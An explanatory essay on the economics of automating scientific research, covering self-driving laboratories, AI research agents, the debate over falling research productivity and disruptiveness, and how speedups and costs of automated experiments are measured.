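# The economic and social effects of automating scientific research

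## Automated research and the economic questions it raises

Automating scientific research means having machines do the work of scientists, technicians and students: reading the literature, choosing experiments, running them, analysing the results and writing them up. For decades, laboratories have used robots to move liquids and handle samples. More recently, software has begun to make some of the decisions, including which experiment to run next. Economists care because most of them attribute long-run growth in living standards to new ideas, so a cheaper way of producing ideas could matter more than a cheaper way of producing almost anything else. They disagree widely about whether AI makes ideas cheaper to produce.

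Efforts to automate scientific research began about sixty years ago. In 1965 Edward Feigenbaum, Joshua Lederberg and Bruce Buchanan started DENDRAL, a program that applied chemists' rules of thumb to work out molecular structures from mass spectrometry data, and its successor inferred new rules by itself, as Manyika, a senior executive at Google, recounts in *Introductory Notes* (2026). Neither program did laboratory work. In 2009 *The Automation of Science*, by Ross King's group, described Adam, a robot scientist that formed hypotheses about which yeast genes code for which enzymes, designed growth experiments to test them and ran the experiments on its own robotics. The group called the resulting knowledge modest and advised keeping a technician nearby.

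Self-driving laboratories, in which software chooses each experiment from earlier results and robots carry it out, spread through chemistry and materials science from about 2019. In *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery*, Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026) judge this first generation narrow because a typical laboratory handles one kind of experiment, relies on human-written rules and does not transfer easily to other materials. AI research agents, which carry out several research steps in sequence with little human direction, followed in 2025 and 2026. In *Autonomous scientific discovery*, Guo, Di and colleagues (2026) survey the shift from single-task assistants to increasingly autonomous "machine scientists". They still expect people to frame the problems, judge the results and take responsibility for them.

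### The steps of a research project

A research project has seven basic steps. Someone picks a question, forms a hypothesis, designs a test, carries out the physical experiment, analyses the data and writes up the result, and then other people check it. Researchers often return to earlier steps, for example when trouble with a design leads them to change the question. Listing the steps separately is still useful because machines have got much further with some than with others.

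People choose most research questions, but algorithms have begun to help them notice what is worth asking. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) gives an example from the economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan. A defendant's appearance predicts whether a judge will order detention before trial, but it was unclear which features mattered. Ludwig and Mullainathan had an algorithm alter mug shots towards the faces that judges tend to release, then asked people to name the difference. People named how well groomed the faces looked, which is unsurprising, and how full they looked, which a researcher would be unlikely to notice unaided.

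General language models, the kind behind chatbots, produce hypotheses at almost no cost. However, *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes an "ideation-viability gap", in which AI systems frequently propose ideas that look plausible in theory but fail because of practical constraints or subtle flaws in method. A laboratory can still test only a limited number of hypotheses, so it has to decide which ones are worth testing.

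Specialised models, built for one scientific task, have had their clearest success in design, the step of choosing exactly what to test. A chemist who wants a drug that binds to a faulty protein faces more candidate molecules than anyone could make, and a model can propose or rank the likely ones. Agrawal and colleagues report three conditions that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gives for a problem to suit such models: a space of combinations too large to search exhaustively, a clear measure of success, and enough real or simulated data to train on. Predicting protein structure met all three. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, has supplied structures for over 200 million proteins, and Manyika says more than 3.3 million scientists have used them. Other fields fit the conditions less well. Agrawal and colleagues contrast biology, where data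 is plentiful, with physics, where the anomalies that prompt new theories are rare.

Robots carry out physical experiments that are repetitive enough to standardise. Some of these robots are in cloud laboratories, which outside users operate remotely and pay for by use. Language models write code for the analysis and draft the paper, but the drafts may save less time than they seem to because someone has to review and edit them. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) treat the net saving as an open question. Other scientists still do most of the checking, with some help from software that reviews papers.

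Agrawal and colleagues assume that human judgment will stay indispensable somewhere in this chain for perhaps ten years. Some of the support for that assumption was already weakening as they wrote. They chose the ARC puzzles, in which a person works out a rule from two or three examples, as an example of reasoning that is hard for AI. Early in 2024 the top models struggled to score above 9% on them, but by the end of that year OpenAI's o3 had reached 87.5%, close to human performance. Scores fell to the low single digits on a harder second version released in 2025, but by January 2026 the best systems had reached 54.2%, compared with 60% for an individual human. Agrawal and colleagues still expected a gap to persist across the wider range of human judgment. High puzzle scores are weak evidence that a model can pick a good research question, but scores have risen so fast that the puzzles are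 also a poor reason to think it can't.

### One closed loop, step by step

A small laboratory at the University of Chicago shows how design, experiment and analysis join up. Its task is to heat silver in a vacuum until it evaporates and let it settle on glass, so that the finished film reflects a chosen share of light at a chosen wavelength. Temperature and time both matter, and so do things that nobody can fully measure, such as the roughness of the glass or traces of gas in the chamber. By hand, each attempt takes a day or more, according to UChicago PME's *Self-driving lab learns to grow materials on its own*. Zheng, Blake and colleagues (2024), in *A Machine Learning Approach Capturing Hidden Parameters in Autonomous Thin-Film Deposition*, built a machine that can make and measure up to 72 films in a row without human help. It works like this:

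1. The machine grows nine films at evenly spaced temperatures between 820 and 880°C, and five lasers measure each film as it thickens. This gives the model something to start from.
2. A robotic handler brings up a fresh piece of glass. The machine lays down a thin calibration layer and measures it, which captures part of the hidden variation. Twenty-four films grown at identical settings had varied with a standard deviation of 0.061 at one wavelength, on a scale from 0 to 1. Taking the early reading into account cut the unexplained spread to 0.032.
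3. The model predicts. It is a Gaussian process, a statistical method that assumes similar conditions give similar results, and for any temperature and growing time it returns both an expected reflectivity and a margin of error. The margin is wide where data are thin.
4. An algorithm picks the next temperature: the one where the model's uncertainty is greatest, relative to the time the film will take to grow.
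5. The machine grows the film at that temperature while the lasers measure it.
6. The model updates on the new measurements, and the cycle goes back to step 2.

After eight turns the uncertainty had stopped falling, and the learning stage had used 17 films. A user could then request a film with a particular reflectivity. The model calculated the temperature and time needed, and the machine made the film. If the film missed the target, its data went into the model before the next attempt. On average, the machine came within 2.5% of the target in 2.3 attempts. The equipment cost less than $100,000.

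Most self-driving laboratories search for the single best recipe, whereas this one learned how results vary across the whole range of conditions. Lee and colleagues call Bayesian optimisation the most widely adopted method for finding the best recipe. It uses the same sort of predictive model, plus a rule for choosing the next experiment. The rule typically balances testing conditions that look promising against testing those with little data.

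Before the Chicago machine started, people chose the metal (silver), the temperature range, the property to measure and what would count as success. The machine explores efficiently within those limits, but it cannot determine whether silver was the right metal to study.

### From the loop to the research agent

A general language model can take the place of the statistical one. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes such a loop, which the company ran with Ginkgo Bioworks, a cloud laboratory operator. The aim was to make protein cheaply in a mixture of cell extracts rather than in living cells. GPT-5 designed batches of mixtures, and a program rejected any experiment that Ginkgo's robots could not physically perform. The robots made and measured the rest, and GPT-5 used the data to design the next round. Over six rounds the system tested more than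 36,000 mixtures and brought the cost of the protein 40% below the best earlier result. The companion paper, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, adds that the protein yield per litre rose by 27%.

Both companies have a commercial interest in this result. It covers one protein in one system, and people still had to handle reagents and improve the protocols. The announcement includes no comparison with an ordinary optimiser running the same number of reactions, so it is hard to tell how much of the saving came from GPT-5's knowledge of chemistry and how much from running 36,000 reactions.

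*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, March 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system designed to automate the whole research process. It works on machine learning, where experiments are computer programs and need no robots. The system proposes ideas and discards those too close to published work. It writes the code for the experiments, runs many variants in parallel and builds on the best. Then it drafts a paper, with figures and citations, and a separate program reviews it.

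Lu and colleagues submitted three of these papers to a workshop at a leading machine learning conference, with the organisers' consent. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI, but not which ones. One paper received an average score of 6.33, above the workshop's acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it as planned. This was a milestone, but the bar was low, since the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, against 32% at the main conference. The team had picked the most promising outputs by hand at each stage, and its own researchers judged none of the three papers good enough for the main conference. The system's common failures included naive ideas, code that did not implement the idea, and inaccurate citations. However, the submissions date from 2025, and the automated reviewer gave higher scores to papers from newer models.

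The reliability of those scores depends on the automated reviewer. On papers from 2025, its verdicts reached a balanced accuracy of 66% against the conference's real decisions, where guessing would give about 50%. Human reviewers also reached 66% in an earlier experiment at another conference, which mostly reflects how noisy peer review is. The software was much more lenient than the humans. It passed 52% of the papers the conference rejected and turned down 17% of those it accepted, whereas the human reviewers passed 17% of the papers that deserved rejection and turned down 52% of those that deserved acceptance. A reviewer that lenient would be poor at screening large numbers of machine-written papers.

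### Why economists treat a research tool differently

Economists describe research with an idea production function, which relates research inputs to the new knowledge they produce. In the simple version that Agrawal and colleagues take from Paul Romer, the flow of new ideas is the product of the existing stock of ideas, the number of scientists, and how productive those scientists are. Unlike the bread a bakery makes, new ideas become inputs to further production, because they join the stock that later scientists draw on. One scientist's use of an idea also leaves just as much of it for everyone else.

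Suppose a new oven lets every baker produce 10% more. Output rises until every bakery has installed the oven, and then the gain is complete. Economists call this a level effect. Now suppose a tool lets every scientist find ideas 10% faster. More ideas arrive in every later year, and if old ideas keep making new ones easier to find, the economy's growth rate can stay higher, which is a growth effect. Much of the dispute about AI and growth is over whether that condition holds.

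The economist Zvi Griliches described a tool of this second kind in 1957. He called hybrid corn the invention of a method of invention, because it was a technique for breeding varieties to suit each locality. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (Cockburn, Henderson and Stern, 2018) applied the idea to AI and argued that its effect as a method of invention might exceed its effect on the efficiency of the existing economy.

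Baily and colleagues think generative AI, the family of models that produce text and images, probably qualifies. They liken it to the printing press and to the microscope, which improved observation across many sciences. As evidence, they cite a rise in AI-related patents, the fact that scientists account for a far larger share of the use of Anthropic's Claude than of employment, and the roughly 60 public companies a quarter that mention AI in connection with research on their conference calls. These measure how much researchers work on AI or with it, not how many discoveries they make, and Baily and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. They also note that earlier machine learning already contributes to productivity growth. If that contribution is fading, generative AI has to replace it before growth rises.

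Oettl (2026) stresses in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* that economic forecasts depend largely on where in the economy the forecaster places AI. Daron Acemoglu, who looks at AI taking over existing tasks, estimates that it will raise GDP by no more than 0.9% over ten years. He leaves out changes to science because he thinks large ones are unlikely within the decade. Charles Jones, who considers machines that produce ideas, has used growth of 10% a year as a thought experiment, though Agrawal and colleagues note that his later work is much more cautious.

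### Productivity, usable results and control

Much of the argument about automated research mixes up three questions that need different evidence. The first is whether research output per unit of effort rises. The Chicago laboratory is relevant here because it produced its films with fewer hours of human work. Economists would want to know whether the same holds for a whole field, and whether the extra output is new knowledge or just more papers.

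Even if automation reduces the effort needed to produce a research result, society may not get usable results sooner or more cheaply. A model may find a promising drug molecule in a week, but the molecule must still go through clinical trials that take as long as before. The 40% saving on protein goes to laboratories, and patients will notice it only if it also holds for other proteins and larger volumes and then lowers the price of a test or a medicine.

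Automating research also raises the questions of who gains and who decides what to study. Two equally productive tools can differ completely in both respects. DeepMind released AlphaFold's predicted structures, and scientists in more than 190 countries have used them. By contrast, the loop that cut the cost of protein ran on one company's model and another company's robots, and a scientist who wants to use the same equipment on a different problem needs access to both.

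## Research productivity: what it measures and why it seems to be falling

Whether automation makes research more productive depends on what counts as output and what counts as effort. The definition that economists argue over most comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They start from an equation that appears in many models of long-run growth:

growth rate of an outcome = research productivity × effective number of researchers

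Research productivity is the growth rate of some outcome, such as crop yields, divided by the effective number of researchers working to improve it. If yields keep growing by 2% a year while the number of researchers rises from 100 to 200, research productivity has halved.

Bloom and colleagues calculate the number of "effective" researchers by dividing total research spending by the average cost of a skilled worker. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* explains that this measure therefore includes spending on equipment. If a skilled worker costs $200,000 a year, a laboratory that spends an extra $2 million a year on robots and computing adds ten effective researchers. By this definition, automation raises research productivity only if progress speeds up by a larger proportion than spending rises, or if spending falls without slowing progress.

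### From computer chips to the whole economy

The best-known example is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, which is steady growth of about 35% a year, continuously compounded. According to the Asterisk magazine essay *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, the effective number of researchers behind this growth rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Research productivity, the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers, therefore fell by 94%, or nearly 7% a year. The essay goes on to dispute the conclusion that ideas are getting harder to find.

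Research productivity also appears to have fallen in agriculture. Yields of the main US crops grew by about 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while research effort grew between sixfold and 24-fold, depending on the crop. The rising cost of developing each new drug is another example. Across the US economy, research effort has grown about 20-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has slowed. In an earlier draft quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2018), Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity halves every 13 years, so the country would have to double its research effort that often to keep GDP per person growing at a constant rate.

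The decline is not universal. According to ZME Science, the productivity of cancer research rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s, which suggests that ideas in a young area may get easier to find before they get harder. But a follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund, cited by the blog Nintil, applied the same method outside America and also found a decline.

### Two explanations, and what each implies for automation

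The simplest explanation for the apparent fall in research productivity is that researchers find the easier ideas first. Engineers used the easier ways of shrinking a transistor decades ago, and each further improvement takes more work.

If that fully explains the decline, automation helps but does not stop it. At the American rate, a tool that doubled research productivity once would offset 13 years of decline, perhaps fewer, because faster research also uses up the remaining easy ideas faster. To hold research productivity steady, the tools would have to keep improving. Automation might still stop the decline if machines can search places that people can't, such as collections of molecules too large to work through by hand, and find easy ideas there.

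Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, offers a different explanation in *The burden of knowledge and the 'death of the Renaissance man'* (2009). As knowledge accumulates, each new generation has more to learn before it can add anything. People respond by studying for longer, specialising more narrowly and working in larger teams. Jones uses this to explain longer doctorates and increased collaboration.

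Automation could address the cause by reducing how much scientists need to learn. A language model trained on the literature of several fields could supply knowledge that would otherwise require several specialists. Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* that AI could let smaller teams do work that used to need larger ones. If Jones is right and the tools work, scientists should start making discoveries younger, teams should shrink, and more people should move between fields. But people will still have to judge the model's proposals, and it is uncertain how much training that will take. If it takes the same ten years as before, automation will not have reduced the burden on scientists.

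Both explanations assume that the difficulty lies in the ideas. *Against the burden of knowledge*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares research to a car that burns more and more fuel without going any faster. The cause could be a hill, a rough road or a worn engine. *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable*, published in Works in Progress, raises the equivalent of the engine problem, which is that we may have become worse at finding ideas. If scientific institutions waste much of their resources, making experiments cheaper will help only to the extent that the waste occurs in the experiments themselves.

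### Measures that move in opposite directions

Discussions of AI in science often use "research productivity" for something other than the ratio above. There are at least five common substitutes:

- **Papers per scientist** is a count of publications. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025), in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, repeat an old warning that the scientific paper is an "elastic yardstick", since researchers decide how much to put in each one.
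- **Citations** count how often later papers refer to a piece of work. They track attention, which is related to usefulness but also to fashion and to the size of the field.
- **Patents** count inventions new enough for legal protection and valuable enough for someone to bother applying. Much of science never leads to one.
- **Disruptiveness scores** use citations to estimate whether a piece of work displaced what came before it.
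- **Economy-wide productivity** is the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not account for. It depends on discoveries, and also on whether firms adopt them.

Castellacci and colleagues go through a similar list and conclude that the measures "do not move together". For example, scientists who use AI publish more and are cited more, but the range of topics they study narrows.

The sharpest case of divergence comes from patents. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) tracked all patenting by US firms over 45 years. Bloom and colleagues measure the relationship between research spending and growth as a whole, but this paper separately measures the relationship between research spending and patents and the one between patents and growth. Neither had weakened. Average patents per unit of research input rose, by 50% since 1977 according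 to Asterisk, although the ratio varies so much between firms that it may have been flat. The decline was in the part of growth that patents don't explain, so a firm with a given rate of patenting grows more slowly than it would have a few decades ago.

Firms may now be patenting more trivial inventions, so Fort and colleagues also counted breakthrough patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Firms produce three times as many of these per research dollar as they did in 1977. Yet the stock market values the average patent less than it used to. Asterisk concludes that markets have become worse at rewarding good ideas, citing evidence that less productive firms have gained market share from more productive ones.

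That is a strong objection to the figure for the whole economy, because many things can keep a discovery from raising GDP. It is a much weaker objection to the chip example, because the market share of badly run firms has little effect on how many transistors fit on the best chips. So both findings may be right. Research can get harder in the fields that Bloom and colleagues examined while weak competition lowers the figure for the whole economy.

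If the shortage is of research effort, adding millions of AI researchers is the right remedy. EIG argues that if Fort and colleagues are right, whatever is slowing firms down may also keep them from using the extra ideas.

### The dispute over disruptive science

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that science and technology had become much less disruptive since the middle of the twentieth century. They had analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, according to University of Minnesota's *Science and technology are becoming less disruptive*. Their measure, the consolidation-disruption or CD index, looks at the five years after a paper appears and sorts later papers into three groups:

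- A is the number that cite the paper but none of its references.
- B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
- C is the number that cite its references but ignore the paper itself.

The disruption score is (A − B) ÷ (A + B + C), which runs from −1 to 1. If six later papers cite only the new paper (A), four cite it along with its references (B), and ten cite only the references (C), the score is (6 − 4) ÷ 20 = 0.1. The reasoning is that a disruptive paper makes its predecessors no longer worth citing. The average score fell by around 90% between 1945 and 2010, to nearly zero, according to the summary in *Disruption eruption* (Curry and Waltman, 2026).

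When a database lists no references for a paper, B and C in the formula are both zero, and a single citation gives the paper a perfect score of 1. Vincent Holst and colleagues in Belgium centred their critique on this flaw in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), and *Nature* published a revised version in August 2026. The analysis they criticised contained about 970,000 papers and 142,000 patents with a perfect score, according to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*. Holst's group opened a random sample of works with no recorded references and found that 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents did have references. These were missing from the database more often for older works, which makes the past look more disruptive than it was.

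Holst's university, Vrije Universiteit Brussel, says almost the entire decline disappears once data errors are corrected, but the title of the *Nature* critique says only that such errors "can partially drive" the decline.

The original team, Park, Leahey and Funk, replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) that the decline persists under the critics' own methods. After they removed every paper without references from the critics' preferred database, average disruptiveness still fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. That change is larger than the shift towards citing older papers (13.2 points) but smaller than the growth of research teams (28 points). When they ran the critics' statistical model on the original data, the score of a typical paper fell by 0.082, roughly the gap between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131).

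Park and colleagues also examined the critics' database and found that a fifth of the records they could match were not research. These included editorials, obituaries and 26 Dr. Seuss books, none of which cite anything. Of the 100 papers that the critics checked by hand, 48 were also in the database behind the 2023 study, and 45 of those had their references properly recorded there. This makes the 93% figure poor evidence about the original study, though these checks don't show how many of that study's perfect scores are mistakes.

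With millions of papers, even a tiny decline would be statistically significant, so the dispute is about the size of the decline. The drop in the index is probably real but smaller than the 2023 headline figure. Curry and Waltman don't take a side, and they note that outsiders can't easily check the findings because the original data are proprietary.

Even if the decline in the index is real, research may not have become less disruptive. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, argue that scores should fall as the literature grows. When there are more papers with longer reference lists, somebody is more likely to cite a paper's predecessors, whatever the paper achieved. After reanalysing the data, they argued that disruptiveness may have risen between 2005 and 2015. Park and colleagues reply that they controlled for changing citation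 habits, and that an independent analysis of 114 million papers also did so and still found a decline.

The patent results have a separate problem, because the 2023 study ignored references to patents from before 1976. A patent from 1980 mostly builds on older ones, so leaving those out makes it look less dependent on earlier work than it was. When Christian Rutzer of the University of Basel and colleagues included the older patents, the average score for 1980 dropped from 0.39 to 0.09, and by 2005 it had fallen only to 0.04, according to heise's *Measurement error*. In *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023), the group also reports that the number of highly disruptive patents has risen since 1980, especially in information technology.

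The number of disruptive works can rise while average disruptiveness falls. INSEAD, Park's institution, says that breakthroughs still happen but make up a shrinking share of a fast-growing literature. Adding many ordinary papers lowers the average even if it has no effect on the good ones.

Some critics reject the disruption index altogether. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (Larrègue and Gingras, 2026) responds to a paper in *Science* that used disruption scores to link older academics, and the end of mandatory retirement, to a decline in disruptive work. *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (Steimer, 2026) describes research in which scientists got better at connecting previously unconnected work as they aged, but disrupted their fields less. Whether older scientists are less innovative therefore depends on which of these counts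 as innovation.

### Objections to the decline in research productivity

Bloom and colleagues' ratio doesn't use citations, so it survives whatever happens to the CD index. It has problems of its own.

The productivity measure may miscount researchers. Scientists differ enormously in productivity, and an expanding profession may have taken on less productive people, which would lower the average without ideas becoming harder to find. Bertolotti and colleagues asked US professors how much salary they would give up for more research funding or fewer administrative duties, and inferred from the answers how productive the professors believed themselves to be. Within a major field, someone at the 90th percentile was about 52 times as productive as someone at the 10th by this measure. The economists treat that spread as an upper bound, since it reflects beliefs inferred from hypothetical choices.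 Dividing research spending by wages corrects for such differences only as far as pay reflects them, and academic pay surely doesn't vary 52-fold.

Quality is also hard to measure. Chip density leaves out energy use and reliability, and GDP statistics can miss improvements in products that people already buy. When they do, true progress is faster than measured progress.

Both objections are reasonable and could change the estimated speed of the decline, but they are unlikely to account for all of it because it is so large. If research productivity had stayed constant, 20 times the research effort would have made productivity grow 20 times as fast. An economy that once grew by 2% a year would now be growing by 40%. Even if statisticians had missed half of all growth, most of the decline would remain. For miscounting to explain the chip example, 17 of every 18 effective researchers counted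 in 2014 would have to be an error.

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* raises the most fundamental objection, questioning why constant effort should be expected to produce constant percentage growth. A 35% improvement meant adding a few hundred or a few thousand transistors to a 1971 chip, but hundreds of millions to a 2014 chip. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies density about three million times. Measured by transistors added per researcher, productivity therefore rose more than 100,000-fold over the period in which Bloom and colleagues estimate that it fell by 94%.

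The usual argument for measuring progress in percentages is that people notice proportional changes in their living standards, such as a 2% rise in income, and that an economy adding the same number of dollars every year would grow ever more slowly. Researchers disagree about this less than the titles of their papers suggest. In *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review for the OECD, Clancy finds considerable consensus that constant research effort doesn't produce constant proportional progress. Whether to call that a decline is partly a matter of taste. It may be the normal condition of a growing economy, and John Van Reenen, one of the economists behind the original finding, told ZME Science that new ideas will keep coming as long as the resources for research keep increasing. A cheap machine substitute for researchers would matter because those resources might otherwise stop increasing.

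### A tool that doubles the number of correct results

A hypothetical field of 100 scientists produces 100 correct results a year. Each result fills one paper with 30 references, and every result is useful to somebody. The outcome the field works on improves by 2% a year. Then the scientists adopt an AI tool that costs as much as employing ten of them. They now produce 200 correct results a year, but half of these interest nobody, and the outcome still improves by 2% a year.

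| Measure | Before | After | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers per scientist | 1 | 2 | Every correct result becomes a paper |
| Citations per scientist | 30 | 60 | The unwanted papers still cite the useful ones |
| Patents | Baseline | Anywhere from unchanged to doubled | Depends on whether firms pay to protect inventions that nobody wants |
| Average disruptiveness | 0.04 | 0.02 or lower | A paper that nobody cites scores zero |
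| Research productivity (percentage points of growth per effective researcher) | 0.020 | 0.018 | The same growth now takes 110 effective researchers |
| Economy-wide productivity growth | Baseline | Unchanged | Nobody uses the extra results |

The citation figure is based on the assumption that all references go to useful papers in the same field. It doubles because there are twice as many reference lists, which is the inflation Petersen and colleagues describe. The disruptiveness score halves even though the useful papers are as good as before.

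The example also assumes that a result that interests nobody has no value, which may be wrong for automated research. The Chicago machine that grows silver films learned from its failed attempts as well as its successful ones, and a specialised model can train on thousands of measurements that no scientist would want to read. If the dull half of the results later improved such a model, the outcome would start to improve faster and research productivity would rise, even if the dull papers were never cited.

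## How much faster and cheaper automated experiments are

Self-driving laboratories could raise research productivity by reducing the effort behind each result. Estimates of how much they reduce it vary enormously. In *Benchmarking self-driving labs*, Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025) mention reports of anything from a 2-fold to a 1,000-fold acceleration. Part of the trouble is that "faster and cheaper" can mean four different things:

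- A search needs fewer experiments, because software chooses them well.
- Each experiment takes less time, because robots work through the night or handle many samples at once.
- Each experiment costs less, because it uses less labour or material.
- The whole project finishes sooner, so that somebody can buy the material or take the drug.

Automation doesn't necessarily make experiments both faster and cheaper. *A mobile robotic process chemist* (Brass, Veeramani and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a robot tending several reactors around the clock could run 12 times as many reactions a week as a human chemist. That gain comes from long hours and extra reactors. If the search were badly planned, the robot would still run the useless reactions, but finish them sooner.

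### Counting experiments

Researchers use two ratios to measure how well a method chooses experiments. Both compare it with a reference method, such as picking experiments at random.

acceleration factor = experiments the reference method needs to reach a target ÷ experiments the new method needs to reach it

enhancement factor = best result of the new method after n experiments ÷ best result of the reference method after n experiments

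Suppose random choice takes 120 experiments to find a reaction with an 80% yield, and an algorithm takes 20. The acceleration factor is 120 ÷ 20, or 6. If random choice had reached only a 64% yield by its 20th experiment, the enhancement factor after 20 experiments is 80 ÷ 64, or 1.25. Both numbers describe the same search, but press releases will probably quote the larger one.

The enhancement factor can't exceed the best possible result divided by the median one, because no algorithm can beat the best possible result and even one random experiment will typically do as well as the median recipe. If the median recipe yields 50%, the factor can be at most 2, since yield can't exceed 100%. A low factor may therefore be due more to the material than to the method.

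The acceleration factor depends on the target. The Boston University laboratory behind the review had earlier used an algorithm to search for the toughest version of a mechanical part. The reference was a grid of 600 designs, each tested three times. The acceleration factor was 18 when the target was the toughest part in the grid, and 56 when it was the toughest part that the algorithm found within a time limit. The enhancement factor was about 1.2.

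### A median of six, and what it is six times better than

Adesiji and colleagues searched the Scopus database for the term "self-driving lab" and found 111 studies, of which only 40% had tried to benchmark their own performance. Their review covers 42 studies and lists 33 acceleration factors, which range from 1.3 to 100 with a median of 6.

The median covers only laboratories that chose to measure a factor and publish it, and a group whose algorithm barely beat chance has less reason to do either. Only seven of the 33 factors come from running both methods as physical experiments. Nineteen come from replaying a search on a table of old results, and seven from computer models. Replays are cheap, but the algorithm can choose only among experiments already done.

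The review finds that the factor tends to rise with the number of variables, such as temperature, time or the amount of each ingredient. This is plausible because a grid with ten settings per variable needs 100 experiments for two variables and 10,000 for four, whereas an algorithm can skip most of those combinations after a few bad results. The median of the factors it lists is 2.5 for searches with one to three variables, 10 for those with four, and 7.4 for those with five to ten. Very simple searches therefore gain little, but there is little evidence that the gain keeps growing beyond four variables.

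The choice of comparison matters at least as much. Sorting the 33 factors by what the new method was up against gives this:

| Comparison | Number of factors | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19 | 5 | 2 to 100 |
| Experiments spread evenly over the range | 6 | 35 | 2.5 to 61 |
| Another algorithm | 6 | 6.5 | 1.4 to 20 |
| Human choices | 2 | 1.3 | Both 1.3 |

The rows cover different materials and problems, so the differences between them are only suggestive. The bottom row matters most to a laboratory deciding whether to buy a robot, because the laboratory's alternative is a person who knows some chemistry, but that row has only two entries. One is a simulated search for the best temperature, in which experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the algorithm needed ten. The other compares people with random choice and involves no algorithm.

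The review also describes a better test, though it doesn't report a speedup factor for it. The test compared an algorithm with 50 expert chemists on a reaction with ten variables. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments. By the 15th experiment the algorithm had overtaken them on average, and within 50 experiments it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did. This is good evidence that algorithms beat experts when there are many variables and a laboratory can run dozens of experiments, but a chemist is the better choice if it can run only five.

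Some high factors also leave out experiments that the algorithm relied on. Smart Dope, a laboratory that makes light-emitting particles called quantum dots, ran 150 evenly spread experiments and trained its algorithm on the results. The algorithm then beat the best of the 150 in four more rounds. The review lists a factor of 37.5, which is 150 divided by 4, although the algorithm needed the first 150 experiments to succeed in four rounds.

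Neither ratio gives any credit for learning what doesn't work. *Return on Experiment* (2026) proposes a measure that does:

return on experiment = information gained ÷ cost

Information here means how much the experiments reduce the uncertainty in a model's predictions. Cost can include time, reagents, money and computing. Suppose two searches each cost $5,000 and find equally good recipes, but one cuts the model's uncertainty across the whole range of conditions by half and the other by a tenth. Their acceleration factors could be identical, but the first search produced five times as much information per dollar. The measure suits mapping machines like the Chicago film-grower. A model that understates its uncertainty will score too high, so the proposal requires laboratories to show that the model's stated margins of error are accurate before anyone interprets the score.

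### Twenty years and $100 million

The boldest claim about self-driving laboratories concerns how quickly and cheaply they could turn a new material into a product. Doing so now takes 20 years and costs $100 million on average, and with these laboratories it could supposedly take just one year and cost $1 million in the best case. The claim comes from *What is an SDL?* by the Acceleration Consortium, which is based at the University of Toronto and builds such laboratories.

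This compares an average with a best case, and the page gives no example of a material that took only a year. Even if a project consisted entirely of experiments, running one-sixth as many would cut 20 years to about three years and four months, and $100 million to about $17 million. Cutting the time to one year would also require experiments to run a little over three times as fast, which robots can plausibly achieve. Cutting the cost to $1 million would require each experiment to cost about one-seventeenth as much.

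Real projects also include work outside the laboratory loop, such as scaling up production. If that work made up just 2% of the original $100 million, the project would cost more than $1 million even if the experiments were free.

Evidence on the pace of whole projects is scarce, and the available evidence doesn't support the claim. *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026) reports that tools for automated synthesis have not considerably changed the overall rate at which scientists discover and make materials. The one-year figure is best read as an aspiration. The consortium acknowledges that self-driving laboratories are often expensive to build, difficult to reproduce and reliant on expertise from many disciplines.

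### When a platform pays for itself

Whether the expense is worthwhile depends on how often a laboratory uses the equipment. In an example with invented numbers, a manual search takes 600 experiments at $200 each, or $120,000, and an automated search takes 100 at $50 each, or $5,000. Each automated search saves $115,000, so a $500,000 platform pays for itself during the fifth search, not counting upkeep.

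Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers. The upkeep figure stands for a technician, spare parts and servicing.

| Changed assumption | Net saving per search | Platform pays for itself in |
|---|---|---|
| None | $115,000 | 5th search |
| 30% of automated runs fail and need repeating | $112,850 | 5th search |
| Upkeep of $150,000 a year, six searches a year | $90,000 | 6th search |
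| Upkeep of $150,000 a year, two searches a year | $40,000 | 13th search |
| Upkeep of $150,000 a year, one search a year | −$35,000 | Never |
| The manual search needs only 130 experiments | $21,000 | 24th search |
| A person does the algorithm's 100 experiments by hand | $15,000 | 34th search |

Failed runs barely affect the cost because each run is cheap. Idle time matters much more. An owner who runs one search a year loses money for as long as the platform exists. One way to avoid this is to rent time in a cloud laboratory, where many users share the upkeep.

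The 130-experiment case assumes that a skilled chemist needs 1.3 times as many experiments as the algorithm, the factor from the comparisons with human choices. Under that assumption, most of the saving disappears.

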